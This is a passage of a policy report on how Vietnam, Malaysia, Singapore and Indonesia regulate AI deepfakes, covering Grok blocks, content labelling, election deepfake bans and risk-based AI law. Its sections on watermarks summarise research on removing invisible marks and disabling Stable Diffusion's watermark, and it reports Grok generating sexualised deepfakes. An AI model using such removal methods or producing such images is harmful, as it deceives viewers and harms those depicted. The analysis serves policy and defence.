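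In June 2026 IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that sexualised deepfakes made with Grok were still appearing. One video on X, made with Grok Imagine, showed the influencer Ashley St Clair dancing in a bikini. She has a child with Musk and had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes. The article also reported that Google's Gemini refused one request but produced an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

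These findings do not show what a user in Jakarta or Manila could make, because they come from European and American organisations and geoblocks work by location. Komdigi, MCMC and the CICC all promised to keep monitoring, and regular tests from inside their own countries would fill this gap. Singapore's regulator already does something similar by submitting undercover reports to platforms. However, its letter of caution to X, reported in March in *Singapore Issues Warning to X, TikTok Over Child Sexual, Terrorism Content* (Abu Hassan, 2026), concerned material from 2025, before the Grok scandal peaked.

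### Was blocking the whole service disproportionate?

The blocks were meant to prevent misuse of one feature, but they also stopped people from using Grok to write, translate or code. There were few complaints, and a determined abuser could use a VPN or keep using Grok within X. Chew Han Ei, a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, told Lee that bans often displace harm as users switch platforms or find workarounds. Gilbert Leong, a lawyer at Dentons Rodyk, added that a ban gives the individual victim no recourse, whereas Singapore's new commission can have her picture taken down. In Indonesia, where no independent body reviews such orders, the ministry could next use the same power against a chatbot that gives unwelcome answers about politics.

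MCMC called its block "preventive and proportionate" because it would last only until Grok had effective safeguards. The best argument for the block is that an internet provider cannot switch off image editing and leave the rest of a chatbot running. Only xAI could do that, and MCMC had asked it to twice before the block. Other chatbots remained available, so ordinary users lost little. In *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026), Chew himself says that access to a tool becomes "a legitimate policy question" when its safeguards are not credible. The small number of complaints also does not prove that there was little harm, because many women will never learn that someone has altered their photographs.

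The reply is strongest for Malaysia, which tried narrower measures first and lifted its block after 12 days. It is weaker for the Philippines, which blocked Grok after X had announced a global fix and xAI had offered to meet Aguda, though the app was still producing explicit images elsewhere. Indonesia kept its block for nine days after Malaysia had accepted X's assurances. The extra time may have helped secure the written commitment, but the public cannot judge whether the wait was justified without seeing the commitment's full text.

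## Labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content

A disclosure rule, unlike an access block, lets people use an AI tool but requires someone to tell the public which pictures, voices and videos it generated. Disclosure is meant to prevent deception, so it is better suited to a deepfake impersonating a finance minister than to a sexual deepfake, which can humiliate someone without deceiving anyone. Vietnam has the most detailed disclosure rules of the four states. Malaysia puts a narrower duty on large platforms, while Singapore relies on advice and Indonesia on requests.

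Disclosure can be a label people can see or hear, such as a caption, an icon or a spoken announcement, or a provenance mark, which is information attached to or hidden in a file for software to read.

### How provenance marks work

Most signed metadata follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of the finance minister opening a bank:

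1. The generator makes the picture and computes a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anything in the picture changes.
2. It creates a record of which tool made the picture and when, notes that AI generated it, and includes the hash.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the provider holds, then attaches the record, the signature and the provider's certificate to the file.
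4. When someone uploads the picture, the platform's software uses the certificate to check the signature and computes the hash again. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the picture since the provider signed it.

An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed record and keeps the old one, so the file contains a history. But this metadata is stored separately from the image itself, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and many services discard it when they compress uploads. A missing record therefore does not show whether AI made the picture.

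An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. The generator shifts the colour or brightness of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key, and a detector with the key looks for that pattern. Suppose the pattern carries 48 bits and the detector reports a match when at least 40 come out right. Compression can then corrupt eight bits without destroying the mark. If each bit read from an unmarked picture is like a coin toss, the chance of a false match is

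$$\sum_{k=40}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\frac{1}{2^{48}} \approx 1.65\times10^{-6}$$

or about one in 600,000. A platform that received 100 million unmarked pictures a day would still wrongly flag about 165 of them. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more damaged marks. A detector also recognises only the scheme it was built for, so a platform needs access to a separate detector for each one.

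Some providers may prefer fingerprinting, which does not alter the file. The provider stores a compact description of everything its tool produces in a database, then searches it when someone asks whether a picture came from the tool. This works only as long as the provider maintains the database and answers queries.

### Article 11 of Vietnam's AI Law

Vietnam's AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Article 11 divides disclosure duties between the provider and the deployer. Those listed below follow the text in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025).

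| Duty | Who has it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Make users aware that they are interacting with AI | Provider | Systems that interact directly with people |
| Add a machine-readable mark | Provider | AI-generated audio, images and video |
| Give the public clear notice | Deployer | Text, audio, images and video that could cause confusion about whether events or people are real |
| Add an easily recognised label | Deployer | Audio, images and video that imitate a real person's appearance or voice, or recreate an actual event |

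Providers must put a hidden mark on AI-generated content whether or not it could mislead anyone. An AI-made cartoon dragon, for example, needs a hidden mark but no visible label. In films, art and other creative works, deployers must label imitations without spoiling the audience's enjoyment.

The law's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-commercial use, so an advertising agency that clones a singer's voice must label the recording, but a teenager who does the same to amuse friends does not have to. Article 7 bans both from erasing or falsifying a mandatory label. Users of medium-risk systems must also comply with the labelling rules, although Article 11 does not itself require them to add a label.

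A pupil who sells sexual deepfakes of classmates is probably a deployer because he is selling them, but labelling the images would not make them lawful, since Article 7 also prohibits using AI to break other laws or infringe other people's rights. Under Singapore's new online safety Act, by contrast, a video with a prominent AI notice falls outside the category written for deepfakes.

### Formats, exceptions and shared responsibility

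Vietnam's government set out the detailed rules in Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026. According to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content*, viewers must see or hear the label before or when they reach the content, and its design must not make it easy to miss. Deployers can put it on the content itself, in a title, caption or description, in the platform's interface or in an audio announcement. Films and artworks can carry it in their credits or accompanying material. However, a label that appears only in a caption is lost when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

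In July a reader in Ho Chi Minh City was still asking Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Gắn nhãn hiển thị đối với nội dung do AI tạo ra* (2026), a newspaper's legal advice column, when a deployer may leave the label off. Vietnam Law Magazine lists these exceptions:

- technical edits that only improve the quality of audio, images or video
- text that AI has corrected, summarised, paraphrased or translated without changing its meaning
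- content for internal use within an organisation
- unreleased content from research, development or testing in controlled environments

Removing background noise from an interview clearly falls under the first exception. Sharpening a blurred face is harder to judge. The exception does not apply if an edit changes the nature or context of the content, and an AI tool may invent features the camera never recorded.

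The decree also covers content that one party makes and another publishes. If a studio uses AI to make a realistic video of a factory explosion for an insurer's advertisement, the studio must give the insurer the information needed for a label, and the insurer must label the video when publishing it. The publisher acts on the information it receives, which suggests that an insurer misled by the studio would not be at fault. It is less clear how much the insurer must ask if the studio says nothing.

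The decree allows several techniques for the hidden marks. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) mentions metadata and digital signatures, while VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) mentions watermarks and fingerprints. The Ministry of Science and Technology is to issue technical guidance on notices and labels, but that guidance cannot add to the obligations in the decree. The ministry could therefore recommend a common format but probably could not impose one, so platforms may have to handle a different format from each provider.

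News organisations have had a separate labelling duty since 1 July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July* (2026). Decree 237 requires them to label text as well as images, audio and video if AI created or edited it and it could mislead people about events or individuals. They also remain responsible for checking what the AI produces, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *AI-generated press content must be labelled under new rules*.

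### The earlier rule and the grace periods

Vietnam had a labelling rule before the AI Law. Article 44 of the Digital Technology Industry Law, in force from 1 January 2026, required AI systems to tell users they were dealing with AI, unless that was obvious. According to VietNamNet, it also required identification marks that humans or machines could recognise, but only for products on a list that the science minister was to issue.

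That rule, Article 44, applied for only two months. Article 33 of the AI Law annuls the earlier law's chapter on AI (Chapter IV), and the law firm Baker McKenzie confirms that the new law replaces the entire older general framework for AI.

The deadline for labelling depends on when a system began operating. Article 35 of the AI Law gives systems already in operation before 1 March 2026 another 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. An image generator launched in June 2026 must comply now, while one launched in 2025 generally has until 1 March 2027. VCI Legal says that labelling became compulsory as soon as the decree took effect, without a grace period, but this is true only for newer systems because a decree cannot override the law it implements. Article 35 does not specify what happens when a provider puts a new model behind an old product name, which AI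 companies do several times a year.

### Penalties

The AI Law sets no fines for a missing label. The government must set them in a separate decree before anyone can impose them, as Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's Draft AI Law* pointed out while the law was still a bill.

Decree No. 401 of 2026, on violations in the digital technology industry, may fill part of the gap. It caps fines at VND 100 million for individuals and VND 200 million (about US$7,900) for organisations, according to *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) in the government's newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. Even the higher fine would be negligible for a frontier developer. The fines will apply from 22 December 2026. Báo Văn Hóa's report on the decree, *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026), is tagged "AI violations", but it is unconfirmed whether these include missing labels.

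Since 1 July 2026, individuals in Vietnam have faced fines of VND 20–30 million (roughly US$800–1,200) for sharing false or defamatory information that harms someone's reputation, according to Xinhua's *Vietnam to fine social media users for spreading fake news* (2026). In May the Ministry of Public Security also proposed tougher penalties for spreading false content made with AI (Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026)). For now, a person who posts an unlabelled deepfake of an official faces a greater risk from the rules on falsehood and reputation than from the labelling rule.

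Vietnam's Decree 134 of 2026 includes compliance with the labelling and marking duties in its copyright rules on works made with AI's help, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. An illustrator who wants to protect such a work therefore has a reason to label it, even without an inspection.

### The American objections

On 20 May 2026, five American business groups, including the software industry association BSA, proposed to Vietnam's prime minister that hidden watermarks and metadata such as C2PA's should count as alternatives to visible labels. They argued in *Quan ngại của Cộng đồng Doanh nghiệp Hoa Kỳ* (BSA, 2026) that hidden marks last longer and are harder to tamper with, and that people who see labels everywhere stop noticing them.

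Label fatigue is a reasonable worry, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Watermarks can outlast a caption, but metadata is among the easiest marks to lose. More importantly, viewers learn nothing from a hidden mark unless the platform reads it and displays the result, which Article 11 does not require. If Vietnam accepted the proposal without adding that duty, a company could comply fully and its audience could still be deceived.

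The groups also wanted whoever publishes the content, including ordinary users, to be responsible for labelling it, because providers and deployers cannot monitor every prompt or track every file. This would reduce their members' work and close the gap for personal use, but it would be hard to enforce against millions of individuals.

### Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia

Since June 2026, Malaysia's Risk Mitigation Code has required licensed platforms to put prominent labels on generated or manipulated media. The code does not cover X, which says it is below Malaysia's user threshold. Platforms are well placed to show labels because they are closest to the viewer, but they first have to know which posts AI made. As of mid-2026, Malaysia had no binding AI law requiring providers to mark their output, so platforms there are not guaranteed any marks to read. Vietnam does require the marks,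 but it does not make platforms read them.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) recommends both watermarks and signed metadata. It says users will see this information only if publishers cooperate, and it suggests standardising which kinds of edit should be labelled. The framework is voluntary, as is ASEAN's similar advice.

Indonesia has concentrated on detection. In September 2025 the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, asked large technology companies for free tools that help people identify AI-generated content, according to VietnamPlus' *Indonesia to crack down on deepfake content*. He cited a 550% rise in deepfakes over five years, a figure from Sensity AI, which sells deepfake detection. A detector that looks for traces of AI generation can work on unmarked files, but its results are uncertain, and viewers must already be suspicious of a file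 to check it.

### Do platforms show the marks?

Two tests from October 2025 suggest that platforms often fail to tell users when content is AI-generated. The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA metadata, to eight social media services. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The online publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found that the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

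The Post's result depends on a single video, but Indicator's much larger sample supports it. Both tests are more than a year old and predate the Vietnamese and Malaysian rules, so the platforms may have improved. MCMC could check this cheaply by repeating Indicator's test on accounts in Malaysia, much as IMDA does with user complaints in Singapore.

### Do watermarks survive?

Watermarks usually survive ordinary handling, but a determined attacker can remove them. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao, Zhang, Su and colleagues tested RivaGAN, a particularly resilient watermark. Conventional attacks such as compression and changes in brightness removed the mark from no more than 3% of images. Adding random noise to the images and reconstructing them with a generative model removed 93–99% of the marks. The reconstructed picture looks much the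 same, but the model generally doesn't restore the invisible pattern.

Kassis and Hengartner reached a similar conclusion in *UnMarker* (2025). Their attack alters the frequencies in an image where watermarks must be embedded, and it needs no access to the detector. Against the most robust schemes they tested, which change the structure of the picture as well as its pixels, the best detection rate fell to 43%. A fraud gang could use such an attack, but most people who forward a video on Facebook would not bother, so watermarks remain useful for tracing what they share.

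### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels may only partly protect people depicted in deepfakes. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), showed participants in three experiments a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings that the video was fake reduced its influence on judgements of guilt but did not eliminate it, even among people who believed the warning.

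Labels on text may have even less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average, and telling people that AI had written them did not significantly change their effect. This is not necessarily a failure of labeling, because an argument can be sound even if AI wrote it, whereas a fake recording deceives people about what happened.

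Labels can also cast doubt on accurate material. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false. This supports Vietnam's decision to exempt spelling corrections and translations, because labelling every text edited or translated with AI would make readers doubt a great deal of honest work. None of these experiments included Southeast Asian participants, who may respond differently.

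### Tools that add no marks

People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can stop it from marking its output. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez et al., 2023) notes that users of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, could turn off its watermark by disabling one line of code. Newer methods build the mark into the model, but a user with the model's files can retrain it to remove the mark or choose a model that never had one.

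Operators of "nudifying" apps can ignore the law. Vietnam's AI Law applies to foreign companies but requires a legal contact point in the country only for high-risk systems. The American business groups describe generative AI as medium-risk. If the ministry agrees, a foreign operator of an image app needs no local representative whom an inspector could question.

The marks will therefore turn up mainly on content from companies that obey the rules. If viewers learn to expect labels, a scammer's unmarked video may look more trustworthy than it would have before. Marking content from mainstream tools such as Grok would still cover much casual misuse, provided platforms read the marks.

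## Deepfakes in election campaigns

An election campaign leaves little time to find a fake, show that it is fake and tell the people who saw it. Singapore bans realistic fakes of candidates during elections, even if they are labelled. Indonesia's Constitutional Court has restricted AI-altered pictures of candidates. Malaysia has only proposed rules, and Vietnam has no election rule on synthetic media.

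### What Singapore's ban covers

The Singapore government said in May 2024 that a candidate shown in a deepfake could go to the police, use the Protection from Harassment Act or complain to the platform, according to its reply, which the Leader of the Opposition published as *Recourse for political candidates affected by deepfake or fake news* (2024). Ministers could also order corrections under POFMA, but these do not reach everyone who saw the fake, as Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, acknowledged in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025* (2025).

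Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act in October 2024 with support from both sides. It came into force on 22 January 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025). Under the Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024), the ban covers content that meets all of these conditions:

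- It is online election advertising, which means online material that people can reasonably regard as helping or harming a party's or candidate's chances.
- Someone made or altered it, at least in part, by digital means.
- It shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would probably, and reasonably, believe it.

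The Bill's examples need very little technology. One is a recording with the "not" cut from "I do not support tax increases", and another adds a long pause between two sentences the candidate really spoke. Covering such simple edits is sensible, because fact-checkers in the Philippines found that these edits still outnumbered deepfakes, according to VERA Files' *AI fakery rises but cheapfakes still rule the race*.

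In Singapore, election deepfakes that flatter a candidate are as illegal as hostile ones, and reposting one is also an offence. Teo told MPs in her *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024) that labelling a deepfake does not make it legal, because viewers may miss the label or someone may remove it.

The ban does not apply to private or domestic messages or to news from authorised agencies. People who shared a fake have a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was false.

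### The election period, declarations and directions

The ban starts when the President issues the writ that calls the election and ends when polling closes. Until nominations close, it protects only people who have paid their election deposit and let the Elections Department publish their names. After that it protects every nominated candidate. In 2025 the ban ran from 15 April to 3 May.

The Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, can direct the person who posted a fake, a social media service or an internet provider to remove the fake or block it for users in Singapore. Teo said the government expected them to respond within hours. A social media company that disobeys risks a fine of up to S$1 million. Anyone else who disobeys risks a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Publishing the fake carries the same penalty.

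Candidates can ask the Returning Officer to act and must declare whether they said or did what the content shows. Officials also test the file with detection software. Teo (2024) explained in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* that officials can act without a declaration only in exceptional cases, such as when the facts are widely known. This exception matters most for flattering fakes, which the candidate may be happy to leave online.

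The declaration is also meant to stop a candidate from dismissing a genuine recording as a deepfake. Knowingly making a false declaration is an election offence, punishable by a fine of up to S$2,000 and a ban on standing for election, and the candidate can also lose a seat already won. POFMA has no comparable penalty for a minister who wrongly calls a recording false. The penalty for candidates comes after a conviction, however, so voters may still go to the polls without having heard a genuine recording.

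### The 2025 general election

The Singapore broadcaster CNA found 73 AI-generated or AI-altered election videos on TikTok between 15 and 19 April 2025, compared with 64 in the previous month, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). Some were obvious jokes that put politicians in football kit or imperial robes. CNA thought 11 might break the new law, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong appeared in seven of those. The most widely seen, with over 70,000 plays, combined an AI-made portrait of Wong, a Thai voiceover and an accurate caption that Parliament had been dissolved.

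Teo had promised that the government would tell the public about any directions it issued, but it does not appear to have announced any against a deepfake. The directions it did announce went to Meta over Facebook posts by two politicians from the Malaysian party PAS and an Australian who had given up his Singapore citizenship, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs (MHA, 2025). Officials were using the 2024 amendment, which had extended the Returning Officer's directions to foreigners' election advertising, but the posts were the foreigners' own statements.

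Some other videos fell outside the ban because the people they showed were not candidates. Before the vote, former president Halimah Yacob went to the police about a deepfake that showed her criticising the government. *Parliamentary Elections, 3 May 2025*, from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, mistakenly describes the video as a breach of the 2024 rules. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) mentions another video outside the ban, of the late prime minister Lee Kuan Yew.

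International IDEA also cites CNA's finding that more than 900 fake Facebook accounts posted over 5,000 comments in about a day. The ban covers such comments only if they misrepresent a candidate's words or actions in sound or pictures. According to MDDI (2025), the digital ministry made no removal requests about fake accounts but worked with Meta, which acted against some of them under its own rules.

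*Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) reports a survey of 2,071 voters taken in the weeks after polling day. About 64% said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content during the election. The researchers suggest that there may have been little abuse, that the law may have deterred it, or that voters may not have recognised it. Teo said in July 2025 that AI had mostly produced memes, parodies and light-hearted voiceovers.

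There is little evidence that the ban deters deepfakes. CNA's count rose from about two videos a day to about 15 just as the ban began, though public interest in the election was also rising and most of the videos were probably legal. It is unclear whether officials examined the 11 doubtful videos and found them harmless or left them alone. Publishing short reasons for such decisions would help voters and candidates understand what the ban covers.

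### Why the ban is narrow

In the 90 days before an election, South Korea bans campaign videos that use AI-generated content, with prison terms of up to seven years. Singapore considered a temporary ban on all political deepfakes but rejected it because it would cover harmless uses, such as improving the background of a campaign video. A narrower rule also makes it clearer to candidates and platforms what they can publish, which is important when they have only hours to decide.

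The best argument for banning deepfakes during the campaign is that a late fake is hard to rebut. Teo gave the example of Slovakia's 2023 election, when a fake recording of a politician discussing vote-rigging circulated just before the pre-election silence period. He had led in the polls but lost, though nobody knows whether the recording was the reason. In Soon and colleagues' survey, about a quarter of respondents said they chose their party on polling day or the day before.

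But 32% had decided before the election was announced, when the ban did not yet apply. Two MPs asked for a longer period. Teo replied that this was impractical because nobody knows the polling date until the writ is issued. A year-round ban is possible, but it would restrict ordinary political argument for much longer.

Singapore's government planned to introduce a code of practice for social media companies in 2025 to address manipulated content between elections. In early 2026, it declined to use POFMA against nearly 300 AI-generated YouTube videos in Chinese that falsely portrayed Prime Minister Wong's position as under threat, because YouTube had removed most of the accounts itself, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026).

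### Satire, control and private chats

Teo assured MPs that memes and satire would be safe as long as they did not mislead anyone about what a candidate had said or done. Cartoons clearly meet that condition, but a deadpan parody in a candidate's cloned voice might not. The ban applies even if only some listeners would reasonably believe the clip is real, and calling it a parody in the caption would not necessarily help. Comedians are safest if they make the fake obviously unrealistic, which rules out some good satire.

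A more serious worry is that the government runs the system. The Prime Minister appoints the Returning Officer, and in 2025 the media regulator IMDA issued the directions as Assistant Returning Officer. People who think officials wrongly removed their post can send evidence to the Returning Officer and then seek judicial review, but few cases could finish within an 18-day election period. The government also keeps some details of its detection tools secret so that forgers cannot evade them, which makes its technical findings harder to dispute.

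Requiring a candidate's declaration in most cases is a safeguard, because officials cannot easily call a genuine recording fake on their own authority. There is no sign that officials used the deepfake ban for partisan ends in 2025, but they hardly used it at all. The Online Citizen, an independent news site, describes the targets of POFMA as mostly politicians, independent media and activists, which helps explain why critics want an independent body to make these decisions.

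The exemption for private messages protects families and friends, but it lets a fake spread from one closed WhatsApp group to another. Large groups that anyone can join count as public. For groups in between, the Returning Officer considers their size, whether they are open and how the members know each other. In *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill* (2024), the opposition MP He Ting Ru supported the law but raised concerns about this exemption and the one for news agencies. Unlike an authorised news agency, an independent website that republished a fake to expose it would have to argue that its post was not election advertising.

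### Indonesia's ruling on candidates' pictures

Generative AI was prominent in Indonesia's 2024 elections. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, softened his image with an AI-generated cartoon of himself and won the presidency. A politician from Golkar, a party that supported Prabowo, posted a deepfake of the former president Suharto, who died in 2008. Teo also describes a doctored recording of a tense conversation between a presidential candidate and a senior party leader.

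On 2 January 2025, Indonesia's Constitutional Court decided a case brought by Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer who sued as a voter. The election law's definition of campaigning includes a candidate's "self-image". According to the court's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), candidates must now use original, recent pictures that have not been "excessively edited/manipulated" with AI. The judges reasoned that misleading pictures undermine voters' right to truthful information and the principle of honest elections. An expert interviewed for Antara's *Pakar nilai penting putusan MK yang atur pelarangan kampanye dengan AI* said voters without strong political commitments often choose by appearance.

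Gugum had also asked the Court to cover voices and to require at least a clear notice on AI-altered campaign material. The Court declined to write a new rule and left the matter to lawmakers, who were planning to revise the election law. It also did not define "excessively", so election officials have to decide how much retouching to allow.

The ruling and Singapore's law address different kinds of deception:

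| Content during a campaign | Singapore | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recording of a candidate, made by an opponent | Banned | Outside the ruling |
| Candidate's own poster with a beauty filter | Allowed if the changes are cosmetic | Banned if the editing is excessive |
| Realistic AI video of a candidate reading a speech the candidate never gave | Banned | Unclear, since the ruling concerns photos and images |
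| Obvious cartoon of a candidate | Allowed | Unclear |
| Deepfake of a former president who is not standing | Outside the ban | Outside the ruling |

The ruling would therefore not cover the doctored recording from 2024. Prosecutors could still use Indonesia's general offence of manipulating electronic information, but a prosecution would probably take longer than the campaign.

### Malaysia before its next general election

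Malaysia must hold its next general election by February 2028. In July 2026 there was speculation about an early vote in late 2026 or 2027, Nuurrianti Jalli wrote in Fulcrum. By then the government had announced no election rules on synthetic media.

Jalli argues that Malaysia's general laws are too slow for campaigns that typically last about two weeks. Prosecutors using the Cybercrime Bill, for example, would have to prove intent, purpose and consequence. TikTok removed more than 1,000 videos after people had voted in the 2022 election, following government pressure over ethnic and religious rhetoric. There is no evidence that AI drove those videos.

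Jalli's argument about speed is only partly convincing, since platforms already carry out most of the authorities' removal requests. It is less clear who should rule on a viral fake in the final 48 hours of a campaign, and she asks whether it would be the Election Commission or MCMC. If MCMC did so through its usual informal requests, a regulator that answers to a minister would be judging material about that minister's opponents.

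She proposes that the two bodies jointly require parties to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered campaign material, as the Philippines did for its 2025 elections. A public reporting channel would preserve suspected deepfakes as evidence and prompt platforms to act. She also wants Malaysia to consider making malicious impersonation an offence under the Election Offences Act 1954. A disclosure rule would suit parties' own advertising, but anonymous forgers would ignore it, so the reporting channel is probably more urgent.

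Malaysian parties already have reason to want clear rules on deepfakes. On 18 July 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched PMX AI, his party's digital double of him. It looks and sounds like him, answers questions on WhatsApp, helps people use government services and gathers voters' opinions. Singapore's law would probably prohibit a campaign video in which such a double could pass for the real candidate, even if the candidate approved it. Malaysia has not decided whether parties may use such doubles in campaigns.

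### Vietnam

Vietnam has no comparable rule, most likely because its elections give the government little reason to write one. Voters choose a National Assembly, but an organisation led by the Communist Party vets the candidates. A deepfake of a leader would do more to threaten the party's authority than to change the result of a vote. Officials can already have it removed at any time under the general rules on insult and false information.

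## Laws that regulate AI systems by risk

A risk-based law regulates AI systems themselves, ideally before they have harmed anyone, whereas the rules on labels and election deepfakes apply to particular kinds of content. It sorts systems by the harm they could do and sets heavier duties for the riskier ones. Software that decides who gets a loan might need testing, records and human supervision, while a spam filter faces almost no requirements. Of the four states, only Vietnam has such a law. Malaysia is drafting one, Indonesia plans to start with presidential regulations, and Singapore relies on guidance and on laws against particular harms.

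Classifying AI systems by risk works best for products with one purpose. An image generator can draw a cartoon dragon or put a classmate's face on a naked body, so lawmakers have to decide whether to classify it by its ordinary uses or its most harmful ones.

### How Vietnam sorts AI systems

Vietnam's AI Law covers foreign as well as Vietnamese organisations and individuals who take part in AI activities in Vietnam. It exempts activities that serve only defence, security or encryption. VGP's translation sets out three classes:

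| Class | Test | How the authorities check |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Could significantly damage life, health, people's rights, or public or national interests | Regular inspections, and inspections when there are signs of a violation |
| Medium risk | Could confuse or manipulate users who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | Reports, sample tests or independent assessments |
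| Low risk | Everything else | After an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it |

The provider classifies its own system before launch. If the system is medium- or high-risk, the provider must prepare a file that explains the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the portal is supposed to issue an identification code automatically, so the notification is a declaration and not a request for permission. Deployers can rely on the provider's classification, but if they change a system in a way that adds risk, they must work with the provider to classify it again.

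Companies have a reason to choose a lower risk class for their systems. Decree 142, which contains the government's detailed rules, removed that choice for high-risk systems. Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* quotes Article 6 of the decree, under which a system is high-risk only if it is on a list issued by the prime minister.

Vietnam's prime minister issued the list of high-risk AI systems on 30 June 2026 as Decision 33, which took effect on 15 August. It names 46 systems, of which 31 are in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two in healthcare, two in banking and one in litigation, according to MLex's *Vietnam releases official list of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The entries include surgical robots, software that ranks pupils, and systems that classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes. Many systems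 count as high-risk only if someone uses their output as the sole basis for a decision, without meaningful human review, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). An organisation might therefore avoid the heavier duties by having a clerk confirm each decision, and the rule's effect would then depend on whether the clerk actually reviews the output.

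A closed list makes clear to companies which systems are covered, but this one has large gaps. Its six sectors do not include recruitment or policing, where a wrong decision can deprive someone of a job or their liberty. The prime minister can add systems without going back to the National Assembly, which makes the list easy to update but also easier to change for political reasons.

### Duties for high-risk systems

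The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. According to Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, the provider must also tell the deployer what the system is for, how to operate it safely and which risks it has found. The deployer must use the system only for its stated purpose, watch for faults, make sure a person can step in, and warn the provider and the authorities if the system could cause serious damage.

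A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements, before launch and again after any significant change. Decision 33 specifies which systems need a certificate from an outside body. Providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves.

Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs an outside certificate, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Decree 142 does not clarify how this applies to a service that a company runs entirely from abroad.

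The law partly protects trade secrets. Providers do not have to disclose source code or model parameters when they explain a system to officials, but during an inspection companies must hand over technical files, logs and training data, subject to the laws on secrecy and intellectual property.

Almost none of the high-risk duties apply yet. The 12-month grace period for older systems, which also applies to labelling, ends on 1 March 2027. Decision 33 also applies this deadline to listed systems launched up to six months after the decision took effect. Listed systems in healthcare, education and finance that were operating before 15 August 2026 have an 18-month grace period, which ends on 1 September 2027. During these grace periods, the authorities can still suspend a system that risks causing serious damage.

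### Incidents, bans and test schemes

Incident reporting applies to every risk class. A serious incident is one that kills or badly injures someone, causes significant property damage, seriously infringes people's rights or disrupts essential services. The provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, who can also demand a suspension or recall.

Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider has 72 hours to report an emergency or a loss of control, and five working days to report other serious incidents. These periods start when the company confirms the incident, which it must do as soon as it has enough initial information. A report on the remedy is due within 15 days of the first report. If nobody can reach the provider, the deployer must report. Reporting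 is not an admission of fault, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

Some uses are illegal whatever the system's risk class. Article 7 bans imitating real people or events to deceive others systematically, if this causes serious harm. It also bans exploiting the weaknesses of children, elderly people and other vulnerable groups, and disabling human control over a system. These bans depend mainly on purpose, so an ordinary image generator does not become illegal just because a customer uses it for fraud.

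Vietnam's law also bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, which could include a fabricated video of a massacre. The ban could give the authorities another ground for acting against critics, since they already treat much criticism of the government as false.

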